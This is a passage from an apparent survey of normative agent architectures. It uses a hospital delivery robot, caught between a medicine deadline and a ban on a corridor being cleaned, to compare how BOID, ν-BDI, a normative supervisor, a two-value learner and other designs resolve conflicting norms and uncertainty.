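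The ban prevails over the deadline because it takes effect before the agent chooses a plan, so the agent never weighs one against the other. The obligation to deliver gives the agent a goal, but plan suppression has no step that compares the length of a route with the time available. The robot would take the long way even if the patient urgently needed the medicine. N-Jason, which schedules intentions by deadline and priority, could at least detect that route B is too slow.

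### ν-BDI: a difference in utility

A ν-BDI agent has one delivery plan with a variable for the route. It simulates both instances of the plan and scores them with weights of 1, as in the flood case.

| Plan instance | Deadline | Ban | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A, 4 minutes | fulfilled | violated | 0 |
| Route B, 7 minutes | fulfilled | not violated | 1 |
| Route B, 10 minutes | violated | not violated | −1 |

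The agent takes route B in the first version and route A in the second. Route B earns no point for respecting the ban because Meneguzzi and colleagues count a prohibition as fulfilled only once it expires, and the cleaners are still at work when the robot arrives. The score differs by 2 between meeting and missing the deadline, but by only 1 between respecting and breaking the ban. So the agent enters the corridor because of how long the cleaning lasts, not because the medicine is urgent. If fulfilled norms earned nothing, both routes would score −1 in the second version, and the designer would have to break the tie some other way.

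The result also depends on how the designer describes the journey. Actions in ν-BDI have no duration, so each one has to update a clock in the agent's beliefs. Meneguzzi and colleagues define an obligation as fulfilled if it is active before a step and the required state holds after it. If the designer wrote the ten-minute trip and the handover as a single step, the late delivery would count as on time. Making the handover a separate step avoids this, because the obligation then expires before the robot hands over the medicine.

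### The supervisor: a tie in the fallback rule

At the start, the robot can enter corridor A, set off on route B, or wait, and the policy selects the legal action with the highest Q-value. The policy was trained without norms, so its Q-value of 95 for waiting is based on the robot using corridor A a minute later.

A supervisor that checks only whether the next step breaks a norm does poorly in both versions. It forbids corridor A but allows route B and waiting, because neither makes the robot late within the next minute. Waiting has the higher Q-value, so the robot waits outside the corridor until the cleaners leave and delivers the medicine at about minute 24. The cleaning robot that waited beside the spilled cereal made the same mistake.

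The designer can add a constitutive norm under which a step counts as missing the deadline if it leaves no permitted route that can reach the ward in time. In the first version, the robot still waits for one minute, because it can leave at minute 1 and arrive at minute 8. Waiting any longer is illegal, so the robot takes route B and complies with no time to spare.

In the second version, no action is legal, even at the start. Each of the three actions breaks one norm and complies with the other, so the fallback rule scores them all at 1 − 1 = 0. The Q-values, which don't take norms into account, break the tie and so determine which norm the robot breaks. The robot enters corridor A because that route is worth the most points.

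### The two-value learner: an effect of discounting

The norm-guided learner minimises expected violations (Q<sub>V</sub>) first and uses expected reward (Q<sub>R</sub>) only to break ties. In the first version, route B causes no violation, so the robot takes it. It sets off at once, provided it estimates Q<sub>R</sub> assuming that it will keep complying.

In the second version, each route leads to one violation. If the agent does not discount violations, both routes have a Q<sub>V</sub> of −1, and the reward of 96 points decides in favour of route A. Suppose instead that it discounts them at 0.99 a minute:

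- Route A: the robot enters the corridor at minute 1, so Q<sub>V</sub> = −0.99<sup>1</sup> = −0.99.
- Route B: the robot misses the deadline at minute 8, so Q<sub>V</sub> = −0.99<sup>8</sup> ≈ −0.92.

Discounting breaks the tie, and the robot takes route B. Waiting also has a Q<sub>V</sub> of about −0.92, but it earns less reward. Any discount factor between 0 and 1 has the same effect, because a later violation always counts for less. This weighting is hard to justify when the later violation might harm a patient and the earlier one might only leave tracks on a wet floor.

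Following Alcaraz's advice not to discount violations in tasks that end would solve the problem here. A tolerance margin of 0.1 would too, because it treats values of −0.99 and −0.92 as equal. In the first version, the same margin would still exclude route A, because it is almost a full violation worse than route B.

The robot's choice also depends on how the judge counts violations. If the judge counts one for every minute that the medicine is late, route B has violations at minutes 8 and 9 and a Q<sub>V</sub> of about −1.8, so the robot takes route A. If it also counts every minute in the corridor and the robot spends three minutes there, route A's Q<sub>V</sub> falls to about −2.9 and route B is better again.

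| Architecture | Route B takes 7 minutes | Route B takes 10 minutes | What decides the second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOID (BIOD) | route B, arrives at 7 | route A or B | which obligation rule comes first |
| Normative AgentSpeak(L) | route B, arrives at 7 | route B, arrives at 10 | the agent has suppressed the plan for route A |
| ν-BDI | route B, arrives at 7 | route A, arrives at 4 | a utility of 0 against −1 |
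| Supervisor with the added norm | waits, then route B, arrives at 8 | route A, arrives at 4 | Q-values, after a tie in the fallback rule |
| Two-value learner | route B, arrives at 7 | route B with discounting, route A without | the time of the violation, or reward after a tie |

All five architectures comply when compliance is possible, though the supervisor needs an extra norm to do so. When compliance is impossible, their results differ, and none takes the urgency of the medicine into account unless the designer has encoded it. For two norms, this is easiest to encode in BOID's rule order. The other architectures would need a weight for each norm.

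### When the robot is unsure

So far, the robot has known how long each route takes and whether the cleaners are still in corridor A. Now suppose that route B takes 7 minutes on most days, but there is a 20% chance that a crowded lift makes the robot late. There is also a 10% chance that the cleaners are still working in corridor A.

The two-value learner can compare these risks if it met similar situations in training. Route A has a Q<sub>V</sub> of about 0.1 × −0.99 ≈ −0.10 and route B of about 0.2 × −0.92 ≈ −0.18, so it takes route A. A ν-BDI agent assumes that its actions succeed, so it regards route B as fully compliant. It takes route A only if it believes that the cleaners have gone and it prefers the shorter trip. N-2APL would not detect the risk of a delay either because, according to Winikoff and colleagues, it assumes that each plan takes a fixed time that is known in advance.

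A supervisor could treat any step that might break the ban as a violation, as the Pac-Man supervisor did with moves towards scared ghosts. It would then close corridor A because of a 10% risk of breaking the ban, leaving a 20% risk that the medicine arrives late.

The robot may also be able to check the corridor before it decides. Broersen and colleagues point out that an agent can sometimes settle conflicting beliefs by making an observation. Looking takes almost no time if the robot can see the corridor from where it stands, but if it has to drive there first, it uses up time it may need for route B.

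### The architectures side by side

The table adds three architectures from earlier sections. "While running" means the agent can take on a norm its designer did not give it, without retraining.

| Architecture | What the norm changes | When it acts | Can the agent violate it? | Conflicts between norms | Uncertainty | New norms while running | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOID | goals | before planning | yes, if a conflicting rule comes first | rule priority | default rules, no probabilities | yes, but each new rule needs a priority | prototype, small examples |
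| EMIL-A | goals | after the agent recognises the norm | accounts differ | the more salient norm prevails | salience changes with experience | yes, by observing others | social simulations |
| Normative AgentSpeak(L) | plan library | when the norm starts or ends | only by mistake | a prohibition removes plans before the agent can compare them | none | yes | working implementation |
| NoA, extended version | labels on options | before choosing an option | yes | labels show the conflict, and the agent deliberates | relies on declared effects | yes, after a consistency check | worked examples |
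| ν-BDI | choice of plan instance | before adopting a plan | yes, for higher utility | number of norms fulfilled and violated | assumes actions succeed | yes, as additions to its beliefs | flood scenario, no running times |
| Normative supervisor | available actions | before every action | if no action is legal, or the norms miss a case | fallback count, then Q-value | none in the norm check itself | yes, by editing the norms | up to 1,000 Pac-Man games per setting |
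| Two-value learner | policy | during training | if unavoidable, or within a margin | fewest expected violations, then reward | learned from experience | no | ten-by-ten grid |
| Language model with checked tool calls | tool calls | before a tool runs | if the check misses it | depends on the check | depends on the check | yes, if the check can read them | mostly proposals and tests of parts |

The two-value learner is the only architecture that accounts for uncertain outcomes in its reasoning about norms, and the only one that cannot take on a new norm while running. It differs in both ways because it relies on experience gained during training.

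There is too little evidence to rank the architectures. The Pac-Man results are the largest set of measurements, but they come from a game with five actions. Nobody has tested a planner and a learner on the same task, so differences in their results could be due to the task.

### How published reviews classify them

Yan and colleagues classify normative architectures by whether they regiment norms. They place BOID's social agents, the original NoA, NBDI and Normative AgentSpeak(L) among those that do. The extended NoA and ν-BDI relax regimentation. A smaller group, including EMIL-A and n-BDI, deals explicitly with sanctions.

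The hospital case fits this classification only in part. Yan and colleagues argue that social BOID agents regiment norms because they always choose actions that fulfil their obligations. This is impossible when route B takes 10 minutes, because a robot of any type then has to break one obligation. Even when compliance is possible, if a BIOD robot already intended to use corridor A before the cleaners arrived, that intention would take priority over the ban. Normative AgentSpeak(L) also regiments only the ban, because its robot misses the deadline.

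Winikoff and colleagues compare their method with seven earlier approaches for BDI agents on four features. They check whether the agent can add steps to comply with a norm, violate a norm intentionally, and consider norms when it selects a plan, and whether the approach works with unmodified software. Only their method has all four. They designed it to have these features, so the comparison shows what is new about it but not that it is better overall. It would have favoured their method less if it had included prohibited states, which the method handles less well.

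The two reviews disagree about NBDI. Yan and colleagues write that its agents select only desires that comply with their adopted norms, but Winikoff and colleagues list it among the approaches that allow violations. Winikoff and colleagues' description fits the rescue example better, because the unit evacuates the aid workers despite a prohibition that applies to it.

The ability to add steps could help the hospital robot a lot. The five architectures choose between existing routes, but a person would probably ask the cleaners whether they could pass. With Winikoff and colleagues' method, the designer could write the norm as a duty to get the cleaners' consent before entering, and add a plan that complies by asking for it. If the cleaners agreed, the robot would meet both norms even when route B takes 10 minutes. But this changes the norm, so the hospital would have to accept consent as an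 exception.

### Which levels cover each other's gaps

A goal-level architecture such as BOID can decide which obligation has priority and which new duties follow from that decision. With the rule ¬on_time → inform_ward, for example, a robot that has given up on the deadline would call the nurses, who might fetch the medicine themselves. Suppressing plans or blocking actions doesn't produce such a goal. However, BOID needs belief rules to detect that the deadline requires corridor A, whereas ν-BDI can work this out from the travel times by simulating each route. A robot that combined the two could simulate the routes first, add the results to its beliefs and then choose its goals.

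The agent could also react to violations it did not expect. Meneguzzi and colleagues have the agent record a violated norm as a belief. They say this could help to model duties that arise from violations, but they leave that to future work. AORTA, a norm module that Yan and colleagues describe, already forms such beliefs and can use them to trigger another norm or plan.

Checks on plans and checks on actions also complement each other, because they happen at different times. Suppose the robot takes route B, and at minute 3 a second team of cleaners closes the corridor ahead. ν-BDI's published control loop would record the new ban but continue with the plan. A supervisor would block the next step, but it could not find another route and might leave the robot standing. The combination works if the supervisor sends the planner a record of what it has blocked and the planner simulates the remaining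 options again.

A learned Q<sub>V</sub> could give the planner the probabilities it lacks. The planner would count 0.2 expected violations for the crowded lift instead of treating route B as certain to arrive on time. For a norm introduced after training, the planner would use its ordinary simulation until the robot had retrained.

Adding levels does not help with errors that all the levels share. If the cleaners have left but forgotten their warning sign, and every module relies on that sign, all the modules will treat corridor A as closed. To detect the mistake, one of the modules needs another source of information, such as the cleaning schedule.

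Levels can also work against each other. When route B takes 10 minutes, the ν-BDI planner chooses corridor A, but a supervisor that checks only the next step blocks the robot at the entrance. If the planner keeps to its choice, the robot takes neither route, and the medicine arrives later than with the planner alone. The planner could avoid this by sending the supervisor a temporary permission for the robot to enter, which defeasible logic can treat as an exception to the ban. But the planner could also issue such permissions by mistake, and the supervisor would then no longer protect anyone from the planner's errors. A reasonable compromise would be to let the planner lift minor norms, such as the ban on corridor A, and require a person's approval to lift the rest.
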